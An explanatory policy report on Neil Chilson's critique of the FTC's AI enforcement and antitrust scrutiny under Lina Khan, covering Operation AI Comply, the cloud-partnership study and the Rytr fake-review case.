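# Neil Chilson on the FTC and AI under Lina Khan

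## Who Chilson is and what the FTC can do about AI

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who works on technology policy, in recent years mostly on artificial intelligence. He was once acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law across most of the US economy. Lina Khan, a legal scholar who became known for arguing that antitrust enforcers had been too lenient with large technology companies, chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT during her term, and the FTC responded to the AI boom that followed with investigations, lawsuits, market studies and new rules. Chilson criticised much of this response, often focusing on how the agency used its powers and how far it stretched them.

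### From software to the FTC and out again

Chilson came to law from programming. In a 2025 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, *Neil Chilson Helps Turn Knowledge Into Benefits for Humanity*, he recalled teaching a computing ethics class as a graduate student, when students were swapping music files across their dorms, and receiving a cease-and-desist letter from a recording company. It seemed to him that the people doing interesting policy work were in law school, so he went. He found that working on copyright policy meant a ten-year fight in Congress against very big opponents ("you're probably going to lose to Disney"). He moved to telecommunications law, where agencies settle questions in months, and stayed about eight years.

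Chilson joined the FTC in January 2014, according to *About Neil*, a biography on the U.S. Congress website, and became an adviser to Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen. Ohlhausen became acting chair in January 2017 and made him acting chief technologist that July. Later biographies tend to drop the "acting", but the FTC's own page, *Neil Chilson*, keeps it. He advised on technology in the agency's cases and led its effort to understand what it called "informational harms", the injuries people suffer when a company loses or misuses data about them. This work matters a great deal in FTC law because one of the main legal tests depends on proof of injury.

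Chilson was still in the post in April 2018, about two weeks before Ohlhausen's time as acting chair ended. By March 2020, well before Khan arrived, he had left the FTC and was writing as a fellow of the Charles Koch Institute. He then worked at Stand Together, a large philanthropic network, and later at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, before joining the Abundance Institute, where he heads AI policy. He knows from experience how the FTC works, but he writes about Khan's tenure without access to the agency's confidential investigation files.

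He is not a neutral observer either. The Abundance Institute exists to promote a policy climate in which new technologies can thrive, and when Chilson joined the Center for Growth and Opportunity in Utah, its announcement quoted him complaining that too many organisations see "nothing but threats" in revolutionary technology. But he does support some enforcement. In the Issues in Science and Technology interview, he called the FTC's work satisfying because so much of it is stopping fraud, and he accepted that government sometimes has to step in where private incentives fail, as when a factory pollutes a river and leaves others to deal with the damage. He doubts that officials can steer a complicated society, and said that in complex systems "you can have influence, but control is limited."

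### What Section 5 bans

Most of the FTC's AI work is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Section 5 doesn't mention software, and Khan's FTC had no general AI statute to enforce alongside it. The FTC (2025) explains what the two quoted phrases mean in an overview of its authority.

A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

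Conduct can be unfair without involving any falsehood. It must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act, whereas the test for deception comes from a Commission policy statement.

The ban on unfair methods of competition is the antitrust part of Section 5. It covers anything that would violate the Sherman Act, which prohibits cartels and monopolisation, or the Clayton Act, which among other things bars acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. How much further it reaches has long been disputed. Before closing a merger or acquisition above certain sizes, the parties must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait. If either agency asks for more information in a "second request", the companies may not close the deal until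 they have complied and a further waiting period has ended.

### An AI accountant that does not work

If a firm charges $30 a month for a program it calls an AI accountant, and the program misses deductions and sometimes picks the wrong tax form, those errors alone don't break any law the FTC enforces. Whether the firm has broken one depends on what it told its customers and what they could do about the errors.

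Suppose the advertisements promise returns "as accurate as a certified accountant's", and the firm has never compared the two. The claim implies that the firm has some evidence for it. A reasonable shop owner would believe it, and accuracy is the reason to buy such a product, so this is deception, even if the engineers sincerely thought the program was that good. The FTC made a similar allegation in September 2024 against DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot as a match for a human lawyer. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) describes the complaint as alleging that the company had not tested the chatbot properly. The firm would also deceive exporters if it knew that the program ignored foreign income and sold it to them without saying so, because they would want to know that.

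Even without a promise of accuracy, there is a plausible unfairness case if the firm's program sends each return to the tax authority before the customer has seen it, and several thousand people get penalties of a few hundred dollars each. The total injury is large, the customers have no chance to catch the mistakes, and a confirmation screen would cost the firm almost nothing, so it is hard to name a benefit that makes up for the harm. The case is much weaker if the program has a confirmation screen and the errors are ones an ordinary customer could spot, because people could then have protected themselves.

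Finally, suppose the firm describes the program as experimental, states its error rate where buyers will see it, tells them to have a person check the result, and refunds anyone who is unhappy. Customers who are still disappointed have bought a poor product knowing its limits, and the FTC has no obvious reason to act. The same goes for a slogan like "accounting you'll love", which nobody reads as a factual claim. But the promise about certified accountants would still be deceptive even with a disclaimer in tiny print. A competition case would require different facts, such as an agreement with a rival to fix prices.

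### From a demand for documents to an order

If the FTC's consumer-protection staff received complaints about the AI accountant, they could open an investigation, which is normally confidential. They could compel answers with a civil investigative demand (CID). Like a subpoena, a CID can require documents and testimony, but it can also require written answers to questions. The staff would presumably want test results, drafts of the advertisements and the log of customer complaints.

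FTC staff typically need a resolution from the commissioners before they can send civil investigative demands (CIDs). The National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update* reported that on 21 November 2023 the Commission approved a single resolution covering investigations of products that use AI or claim to. The FTC said the resolution would last ten years and make CIDs easier to issue, while the Commission would keep its authority over when they are issued.

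The firm can petition to narrow or cancel the demand, and the full Commission decides. If the firm still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to enforce the demand, and the firm risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. A CID is unpleasant and often expensive, but it is not an accusation. The OpenAI matter was at this stage in July 2023, when David Hamilton of the Associated Press reported that the FTC had sent the company a 20-page demand for information.

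The Commission makes its accusation in a complaint, which it may issue when it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking or has broken the law. That standard is much lower than proof. The firm then chooses whether to settle or fight.

If a company settles, it signs a consent agreement in which it admits no liability and gives up its right to have a court review the order. The Commission puts the proposed order out for public comment, usually for 30 days, and then decides whether to make it final. The order might bar our accounting firm from making accuracy claims it cannot back up, and such orders often last 20 years. Once the order is final, every violation exposes the firm to a civil penalty. But no judge has ruled on whether the FTC's reading of Section 5 was right, so settlements are weak evidence of what the law requires of anyone else.

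A firm that fights the FTC usually does so in one of two places. In the agency's own process, FTC staff lawyers argue the case before an administrative law judge, whose decision either side can appeal to the full Commission, which issued the complaint. The firm can take the case to a federal court of appeals only after the Commission rules. The FTC can instead skip this process and ask a district court for an injunction.

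The FTC has limited power to collect money from companies that break the law. A first violation of Section 5's general ban carries no fine. The FTC can generally seek civil penalties only if the company broke an existing order or a rule, or knew that the Commission had already condemned the same practice in a litigated case against someone else. To win refunds after an administrative case, the FTC must convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It could get refunds more easily through injunction suits until the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2021.

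### Studies and rules

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order companies to file written reports about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. For a study of tax software, the Commission might send orders to every large seller and then publish a report on how the industry works. The orders are compulsory. A company that ignores one gets a notice of default and, after a 30-day grace period, owes a penalty for each day it fails to comply.

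An FTC study can look like an investigation from the outside. When the agency sent 6(b) orders about AI partnerships to five companies in January 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft Face FTC Inquiry on AI Partners* (2024) used the words "subpoenas" and "probe". The two are not fully separate. The FTC said when it announced the orders that findings from such studies can inform its later actions, so a company that receives an order has reason to worry about what it writes down.

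The order against the AI accountant would bind that firm, while a rule against, say, unsupported accuracy claims for tax software would bind every seller from the day it took effect. The FTC could seek penalties for a knowing first violation of the rule, and could sue for redress whether or not the seller knew about it.

Congress made such rules slow to write. Under Section 18 of the FTC Act, the agency must have reason to believe that a practice is prevalent, define it specifically, and offer informal hearings with limited cross-examination. In May 2023 the FTC held its first such hearing in 20 years, on a proposed rule against impersonation fraud. Chilson took part, and wrote on the blog Truth on the Market that there was a technical delay of about two hours. Other statutes, such as the one on children's online privacy, let the FTC make rules on particular subjects more quickly.

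### The FTC's main steps on AI, March 2023 to January 2025

Most of these entries come from the list of AI work that the FTC (2025) compiled at the end of Khan's term.

- **March 2023:** The FTC asks for public comment on cloud computing, including its role in AI.
- **June 2023:** Staff publish a post on competition concerns in generative AI.
- **July 2023:** News organisations report the investigation of OpenAI.
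- **October 2023:** The agency holds a roundtable on generative AI and creative work.
- **November 2023:** The Commission approves the ten-year resolution on CIDs in AI investigations.
- **December 2023:** The FTC announces a ban on the use of facial recognition by Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain.
- **January 2024:** It orders Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information for a 6(b) study.
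- **February 2024:** It proposes a rule against impersonating individuals, with AI deepfakes in view.
- **March 2024:** It joins the Justice Department in a court filing on hotels that set prices by algorithm.
- **July 2024:** It opens a 6(b) study of surveillance pricing, meaning prices that sellers tailor to a person's data.
- **August 2024:** It issues a final rule against fake reviews, including AI-generated ones.
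- **September 2024:** It announces Operation AI Comply, a group of cases over deceptive AI claims and schemes.
- **November 2024:** It amends its telemarketing rule, in part to help it act against AI robocalls.
- **January 2025:** It publishes the staff report on AI partnerships and refers a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department.

Chilson argues that the FTC does best when it applies general law case by case to conduct that hurts consumers, and that under Khan it too often went beyond this method. In *The Post-Chevron Case for More Case-by-Case* (2024), he recommended the method to Congress as a model for other regulation.

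## Whether AI markets needed antitrust scrutiny

Khan began warning about competition in AI within months of ChatGPT's release, while the market was still taking shape. She thought this was the right time, because enforcers had waited too long with the last generation of technology companies. Chilson thought that AI was already fiercely competitive and that overregulation was the main threat to that competition.

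### Khan's case for acting early

Khan made her argument in a guest essay for the New York Times in May 2023. *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023) reports that she called the growth of technology companies two decades earlier a "cautionary tale". She said they had offered free online services, made money through "extensive surveillance", and come to dominate the internet. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Keep the FTC’s Hands off Artificial Intelligence*, by one of her critics, quotes her complaint that a revolutionary set of technologies had ended up "concentrating enormous private power over key services". She feared the same would happen in AI because "a handful of powerful businesses" already controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that startups needed.

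Khan also cited two older cases as antitrust successes. The government sued IBM in 1969, when it had about 70% of the computer market, and under that pressure IBM began to sell its software separately from its machines. She credited this with "trillions of dollars of growth". The government sued AT&T in 1974, and in a 1982 settlement the company agreed to give up its 23 local telephone subsidiaries. Khan thought decades of innovation followed.

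At a House hearing in April 2025, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute cited the same lawsuit against IBM as a failure, since the government abandoned it after 13 years. Both accounts could be right, because the threat of losing may have changed IBM's behaviour anyway, but it is hard to know how much of the software industry to credit to the lawsuit.

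In a June 2023 post, FTC staff explained how large companies could limit competition in AI. Suppose a startup wants to train a model from scratch. It needs many specialised chips for a few months, so it rents them from a cloud company that also sells its own models and has a partnership with a rival developer. The cloud company could hurt the startup without turning it away, by offering it worse terms than its partner gets or by bundling its own chatbot with products the startup's customers already use. Staff also worried that large companies would buy young rivals, use non-compete clauses to keep scarce engineers, and charge customers heavily for moving their data elsewhere. If the startup gives up, enforcers may have no competitor left to protect, which helps explain why Khan wanted to act quickly.

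In January 2024 the FTC held a summit on AI and sent its 6(b) orders to five companies. Khan warned at the summit about "bottlenecks", meaning scarce inputs such as chips and cloud computing. According to Chilson's summary in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (2025), she feared that dominant companies would exploit these bottlenecks through coercive contracts or unfair pricing.

Six months later she signed a statement with the heads of the US Justice Department's antitrust division and the EU and UK competition authorities. In *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024) warned that a few companies could control the key inputs, that large technology firms could extend their existing power into AI, and that partnerships between the two groups could make both problems worse. They wanted to deal with these risks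 before the harms became "entrenched or irreversible". They accused nobody and accepted that some partnerships might be harmless.

### An ecosystem instead of a market

Chilson's most detailed reply, *Public Interest Comment on Topics from the Department of Justice*, came in mid-2024, after the Justice Department and Stanford University held a workshop on AI competition. He started from the claim that AI isn't a single market. An AI app on a phone may send its requests to an OpenAI model, which runs on Microsoft's cloud, which uses Nvidia's chips. These layers make up the "AI stack", and each has its own economics. A model costs a great deal to train but very little to supply to one more user, so its developer gains a lot from being big. Each additional chip or data centre is expensive, which limits the advantage of size in those layers.

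The layers also affect each other. If one company controlled the supply of chips and charged too much, model developers would have a reason to make their own, and the chip company would know it. Chilson quoted the scholar Thibault Schrepel, who thought this was already happening, with OpenAI reportedly trying to raise $7 trillion for chips and computing power and Nvidia pushing down the cost of training. An enforcer who looked only at the chip market would miss that pressure. But the OpenAI example also suggests a limit to the pressure, since very few companies could replace a chip supplier if doing so costs anything like $7 trillion.

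Chilson objected more broadly that standard antitrust analysis is static because it concentrates on current products, market shares and prices, and nearly ignores products that someone is about to invent. He preferred the dynamic competition approach associated with the economist David Teece, which considers innovation, firms' capabilities and potential entrants. Teece thinks innovation drives competition at least as much as competition drives innovation, which is the effect enforcers usually cite.

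Chilson's example was ChatGPT. Google's search engine shows a list of links, sells advertising beside them, and learns from which ones people click. A chatbot gives one answer, which leaves no obvious place for advertisements and no clicks to learn from. Google could copy the format, but it would risk taking business from its own search engine. A study of search engines in 2021 would have found no company able to threaten Google in this way.

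Khan had attacked static analysis too. Chilson cited her 2017 article on Amazon, which criticised antitrust's emphasis on "short-term price effects". But they disagreed about what should replace it. He thought that she and her allies wanted legal presumptions and rules about market structure, and would largely abandon case-by-case economic analysis, whereas Teece's approach requires more of it. Khan worried that incumbents who held the inputs would keep competitors from ever getting started, while Chilson worried that enforcers would do so by blocking the deal or product that would have made a new competitor possible.

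They differed similarly over interoperability, the ability of one company's software to work with another's. The joint statement named it as a principle for protecting competition and promised close scrutiny of companies that refused it on privacy or security grounds. Chilson expected language models to provide much of it without help. A model can operate a website through the same screen a person uses, so a company that tries to block the model will probably annoy its human customers too. He concluded that government mandates would become less necessary, though he admitted that incumbents could still use contracts and the law to keep others out.

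### One investment, analysed twice

Suppose a cloud company with 30% of its market invests $4 billion in a young developer of AI models, which agrees to spend most of the money on the investor's cloud.

A static analysis would begin with what the two companies sell now. One sells computing and the other sells models, so there are no market shares to add together, and the deal looks harmless unless prices are likely to rise soon. If the cloud company also sells a popular model, the analyst will worry about the combined share, even though both models may be obsolete in two years.

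A dynamic analysis would compare what each company could do with and without the deal. The developer might have good researchers but no sales force, and might have been unable to find the money elsewhere. Its models might make the cloud more useful, and several other developers might be at the same stage. In that case the investment probably adds to competition. Chilson pointed out that young firms often fail for reasons unrelated to their rivals, and that money from a large company can help them mature.

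In a different hypothetical case, the investor is a search monopolist that wants to buy the developer outright. The developer's chatbot works and makes money, and a capable team could run the business for another decade. The chatbot would take away the monopolist's main revenue and make its skills less valuable, and nobody else has anything similar. This purchase meets all seven of Teece's conditions for identifying a dangerous acquisition. A static analysis that treats search engines and chatbots as separate products could easily miss the problem. The dynamic approach can therefore be stricter, and Chilson wrote that it was "not necessarily a free pass" for such deals. He thought similar conditions could apply to investments, but noted that the law treats investments differently because both companies stay in the market.

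Chilson also acknowledged that the approach was unfinished and that researchers were still working out how enforcers could use it in investigations. Its seven conditions cover the buyer, the company it buys and that company's close rivals, but not the effects on other developers who need the buyer's chips, which were one of Khan's main worries. Enforcers could presumably consider those too, since Chilson wanted agencies to follow effects from one layer to the next, but he didn't show how.

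The approach also requires an enforcer to know what the contracts say and what each party could do alone. Companies rarely publish these facts, and a 6(b) study is one of the few ways to get them before anyone has brought a case. In 2024 Chilson listed the FTC's inquiry into AI partnerships among the investigations his framework could help. By April 2025 he was presenting the inquiry to Congress as the product of the agency's scepticism.

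### Eleven developers, 30% and 7%

Chilson gave that testimony, a look back at Khan's tenure, at the hearing where Melugin spoke. He told the subcommittee that her agency had met the whole AI ecosystem with suspicion. He complained that the June 2023 staff post ran through "a laundry list" of possible harms and "said nothing" about the technology's obvious power to disrupt incumbents. This is a bit unfair, because staff did write that open-source image generators had rapidly overtaken the proprietary models that inspired them, and that open source might let more companies compete. But they wrote little about the threat that chatbots posed to companies like Google, and he was right that the post was mostly gloomy.

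Chilson then gave figures from 2024 and early 2025 for different layers of the AI stack. Eleven developers worldwide had produced models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Amazon, the largest cloud provider, had about 30% of the cloud market, down from 33%. Accenture, the biggest seller of generative AI services to businesses, had only 7% of that market. He added at the hearing that the price of access to leading models had fallen by 80 or 90% in a year.

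The Accenture figure is irrelevant to Khan's main worry, which was about chips and cloud computing. The cloud figure is more relevant, but it covers cloud computing of every kind, and a company can have a modest share of that and still be one of the few places to rent thousands of AI chips at once. Chilson described the market as a contest between three American giants, the same three that had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave no market share for chips. He acknowledged Nvidia's "dominance in GPUs", the chips that most developers train on, and attributed it to Nvidia having been first and most innovative. That explanation matters legally because antitrust law doesn't punish a company for outcompeting its rivals, but a startup that can't get chips has the same problem however Nvidia became dominant.

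Chilson's strongest statistic is that eleven developers had trained models at the scale of GPT-4. The count, from the research group Epoch AI, is based on the scale of training, so it is evidence about access to computing power as well as about quality. It is hard to believe that a few companies had closed off the supply of computing power when eleven developers had obtained that much of it, and the fall in prices also suggests that they had not. But the count doesn't separate developers that owned data centres or had a cloud company's backing from those that had to rent like anyone else, and it leaves out anyone who gave up for lack of chips.

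Chilson told Congress that the real threat to competition in AI was overregulation. He relied on the economist George Stigler, who argued that established firms use political influence to shape rules that keep rivals out. Compliance costs make this worse, because large companies can afford lawyers more easily than small ones. This is a good argument against paperwork required of every developer, but a weaker one against a study that sent orders to five companies, none of them small.

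### What the FTC found in the contracts

The results of that study had come out in January 2025, in the last days of Khan's term. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. Press and company reports put Microsoft's investment at $13.75 billion, Amazon's at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion. Much of the money was due to return to the investors, as Anthropic had reportedly promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. FTC staff called this "circular spending". They also found that one investor took comfort in being able to resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

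The investors gained customers, and some also gained access to their partners' technology and confidential finances while building competing models. One of them saw weekly revenue data. The developers got large discounts, engineering help and a route to business customers, but leaving a partner's cloud could be hard. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and was apparently still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google design AI chips that are available only through their own clouds, and software written for one type of chip may not run on another.

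Alvaro Bedoya discussed these findings at the April hearing. He had served with Khan as an FTC commissioner and was contesting his removal by President Trump. Bedoya argued that the partnerships might give cloud companies a reason to withhold capacity from startups they had no stake in. He said this was "not hypothetical" and quoted an internal document in which a cloud provider admitted it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing.

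The document is good evidence that chips were scarce, but it is weak evidence of a motive. It dates from 2023, when some developers waited months for AI chips. The full passage in the FTC report adds that these startups couldn't commit to long contracts, so a cloud company might have put them last even if it had never invested in anyone. Staff also wrote that it was unclear whether the situation had changed since, which Bedoya didn't mention in his oral testimony. Another internal document comes closer to his point. In it, a cloud provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and that this led to hoarding.

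Bedoya's other example was Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion, which Nvidia abandoned in 2022 after the FTC sued. By the morning of the hearing, he said, Arm was worth $114 billion. Arm did well on its own, but the AI boom would probably have raised its value under any owner, and its share price isn't evidence of how Nvidia would have treated the rivals that depended on Arm's designs.

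Chilson didn't respond to either example. When Jim Jordan, the chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked the other witnesses about Bedoya's warnings, Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, answered the question about partnerships, and Chilson answered one about privacy. Coniglio said that it was much too early to worry about cloud companies shutting out rivals, because the cloud and model markets both had many competitors, and that the partnerships gave developers long-term capital. Earlier in the hearing, though, he had warned against assuming that fast-moving markets will always correct themselves.

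FTC staff wrote that their report did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies. They also noted that the UK authority had opened and later closed merger inquiries into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic.

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who succeeded Khan as chair later that month, thought staff should have reported only the facts. He explained in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) that he voted to publish the report because the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. But he called the chapter on possible future harms speculation and told readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He thought a quick study of three deals couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry. Like Chilson, he feared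 that hasty regulation would strangle AI. He also wanted the FTC to be a "vigilant competition watchman" in case large technology companies took control of AI developers to protect themselves from competition. This concern resembles the third risk in the statement Khan had signed.

### Open weights

Chilson came closest to agreeing with Khan's FTC on open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. In July 2024, FTC staff published a statement recognising these models' benefits for competition and innovation. Chilson applauded the statement and Khan's online comments.

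Training a large model from scratch takes enormous computing power, but adapting an existing one can take very little. FTC staff noted in 2023 that one popular technique let developers adapt a model on consumer-grade chips. A small company with a good open model can therefore compete on how well it serves customers such as dentists or insurers, without first raising a large sum of money. Chilson thought open models might eventually turn the underlying technology into a commodity that gives nobody a lasting advantage.

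Chilson feared that governments would restrict open models, and wanted the FTC to advise state legislatures against it. FTC staff warned in their post instead about companies that go "open first, closed later", attracting users with a free product and locking them in once it has grown. In January 2025 staff observed that none of the five companies in the 6(b) study had released its flagship model with open weights. At the April hearing, Chilson reported that OpenAI had just announced an open-weights model, joining Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

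Open weights help less when a company needs thousands of chips to serve its customers. Chilson wrote that if models become a commodity, the real value "may migrate to compute", among other things. If he is right, open models could weaken the large developers but still leave chip makers and cloud companies with the power that worried Khan.

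## Consumer-protection cases and Operation AI Comply

Khan argued that the FTC could police AI products under existing law. "There's no AI exemption to the laws on the books," she told an agency roundtable in October 2023. The Washington Times (2023) reported that she said collusion, discrimination and deception were still illegal, and that the FTC had found thousands of concerns about AI in its complaint database.

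This is hard to dispute as a statement of law. A company that lies about an AI accountant is in the same legal position as one that lies about a human accountant. But it doesn't establish whether a particular company has broken the law, and an agency can still apply an old statute to AI in a new way.

Chilson had said something similar in May 2023, the day after OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed licensing AI at a Senate hearing. He told The Federalist's podcast that laws and agencies already existed for many of the harms that worried senators, such as consumer fraud. He had just used ChatGPT to help write a satirical proposal for an agency to regulate all intelligence, including human intelligence. He argued that government should look at particular uses of AI. Vehicle regulators could handle self-driving cars, and the FTC might be the right agency for general-purpose tools like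 ChatGPT. But he thought the FTC lacked a "particularly good recent track record" of focusing on where consumers are injured, and that it had become more political.

Chilson is not known to have commented publicly on the OpenAI investigation, Operation AI Comply or the Rytr case, so his views on them can only be inferred.

### The demand to OpenAI

Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) quotes the civil investigative demand that the FTC sent OpenAI in July 2023. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices, and whether it had deceived people about "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm". It asked how OpenAI trained its models, what it told the public about them, and how it assessed their risks. Hamilton reported that the FTC was looking at OpenAI's scraping of public data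 and at false information in ChatGPT's answers.

The FTC's questions about data security were familiar, but its questions about reputation were more unusual. Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells someone that a local dentist has lost her licence. The dentist may lose patients, though she has never used ChatGPT and OpenAI has never promised her anything. The FTC would have a plausible deception case if OpenAI had overstated to users how reliable ChatGPT's answers were. Otherwise, the FTC would probably have to argue that releasing the chatbot was unfair, and then weigh the dentist's injury against all of ChatGPT's benefits.

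The Competitive Enterprise Institute saw the demand as part of the FTC's aim to "insert itself into every corner of the U.S. economy". That somewhat exaggerates the significance of a request for information, though this one covered most of OpenAI's business. The FTC filed no complaint against the company during Khan's term.

### Four cases about false claims

On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced five actions under the name Operation AI Comply, one of which it had already filed in June. In four of them, the FTC accused a company of making false or unsupported claims about what it sold.

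DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it would replace a $200 billion legal industry. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. The FTC alleged that the website check didn't work, and that the company had neither hired lawyers nor tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a lawyer. DoNotPay settled and agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the product's limits, and stop claiming that it could replace a professional unless it had evidence.

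The other three companies sold online shops that were supposed to earn money with the help of AI. Ascend Ecom charged people tens of thousands of dollars to open a shop and tens of thousands more for stock, promising a five-figure monthly income by the second year. According to the FTC, Ascend's customers lost at least $25 million, and customers of FBA Machine, which called its business "risk-free", lost over $15.9 million. Ecommerce Empire Builders charged up to $35,000 for a shop, and the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for its claim that clients could make $10,000 a month. Federal courts temporarily halted all three businesses and put them under receivers while the lawsuits continued.

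All five commissioners voted for each of these four cases. The same law would have applied if the sellers had credited their profits to ordinary software instead of AI. AI mattered mainly because it made the promises easier to believe.

The FTC continued this kind of enforcement after Khan left. In April 2025 Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, agreed to settle allegations that it had exaggerated the tool's performance. In September 2025 Ferguson, by then the chair, said the agency should enforce existing laws when conduct involves AI "no differently than when it does not" (Inside Privacy, *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*). This is very close to Khan's slogan. Ferguson repeated the commitment to lawmakers in April 2026 (Koenig 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

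### Rytr's review generator

The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing assistant with 43 "use cases", including emails, story plots and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review". Subscribers paid $9 a month for 100,000 characters or $29 for unlimited text. To get a review, they chose a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed in a few words, and asked for up to three versions.

The FTC's *Complaint* gives examples of reviews Rytr generated. One user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and Rytr produced a review in the voice of a thrilled dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user typed "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", and got a review that began "I am a roofer by trade".

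The FTC alleged that 24 subscribers had each used the feature to generate more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone, or about 1,260 a day.

The FTC charged Rytr on two counts. The first was that Rytr had given its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, which would make it liable even if it had deceived no one itself. This theory comes from a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The shops that bought the clothing knew the truth, but their customers didn't, and the Court held the company responsible for supplying the means of a fraud.

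In the second count, the FTC alleged that offering the feature was unfair. It argued that shoppers can't tell fake reviews from real ones, and that fake reviews waste shoppers' money and divert sales from honest businesses. It saw no benefit to weigh against this harm, because it thought the feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use".

Khan and the other two Democrats voted for the case, and the two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against it.

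### The two dissents

Ferguson (2024) focused on the first count in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He wrote that the FTC had traditionally used the theory against companies that gave others misleading marketing material, or products that were inherently deceptive or useful only for breaking the law, such as punch boards made for illegal lotteries. He accepted that a company could also be liable for supplying a tool with honest uses, but only if it knew or had reason to know that the customer would use it to deceive. Without that condition, he argued, the FTC could take action against the makers of pencils and word processors. He also thought that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write raised free-speech problems.

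Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, disputed the second count. She said that the FTC had treated first drafts as finished reviews and hadn't shown that anyone had posted one. An honest customer might read the invented line about shedding, remember that the dog had been shedding more, and correct the draft, telling other shoppers something the customer might have forgotten to mention. She also asked why Rytr would offer three versions to compare if it expected people to post them without checking them. But three versions are just as useful to someone who needs many fake reviews that don't look alike.

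The lack of evidence that reviews were posted didn't automatically defeat the case, because Section 5 also covers conduct likely to cause injury. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group that supported the settlement, pointed out that even regulators can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones. However, the FTC had the text of some of Rytr's drafts and could presumably have searched review sites for it. There is no sign that it found even one match or that it looked, which is a real weakness in the case.

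The volume of reviews is better evidence. Nobody could write 1,260 reviews a day of replica handbags and watches from honest experience, and Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the bulk drafts seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that Rytr's own records gave it reason to know what was going on, which would satisfy Ferguson's test. Ferguson didn't discuss these figures in his dissent, but the FTC also didn't allege that anyone at Rytr had looked at the records. The FTC would probably have had a stronger case if it had accused Rytr of continuing to serve particular customers after their use became suspicious, instead of treating the whole feature as illegal.

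### The final order and its reversal

Eight commenters wrote to the FTC about the settlement, four in favour and four against. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked the agency to withdraw it. Its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) objected to extending liability to "multi-use tools that are not designed or intended" to deceive anyone. In *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, the law firm Kelley Drye considered the case novel because it held a company directly liable for what others might do with its product, and thought AI had little to do with the novelty.

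The majority answered its critics in letters on 16 December 2024, when it made the order final by the same 3-2 vote. The FTC (2024) wrote that the case was "narrowly focused" on its facts, and that simply offering a review generator wasn't necessarily illegal. The majority considered this one illegal because it could produce unlimited, detailed reviews from almost no input, and because subscribers had used it to generate thousands.

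The order was broader. According to the analysis in the Federal Register (2024), it barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to reviews or advertised for writing them. That would include a service that asked customers about their own experience and limited them to a few reviews a month. But the order did little to stop people from generating fake reviews with Rytr's other tools. Three consumer and privacy groups had asked the FTC to make Rytr restrict prompts that were clearly meant for bulk reviews, and the majority declined. The order put little burden on Rytr, which had already dropped the feature and didn't have to pay anything.

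A year later, on 22 December 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador voted 2-0 to cancel the order, with Rytr's consent. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* follows the two dissents closely. The Commission found that Rytr hadn't written deceptive marketing material, that its tool wasn't inherently deceptive, and that nobody had alleged Rytr knew of any published fake reviews. It also found no adequate allegation of injury. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of consumer protection, said in the FTC announcement that the agency shouldn't condemn a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

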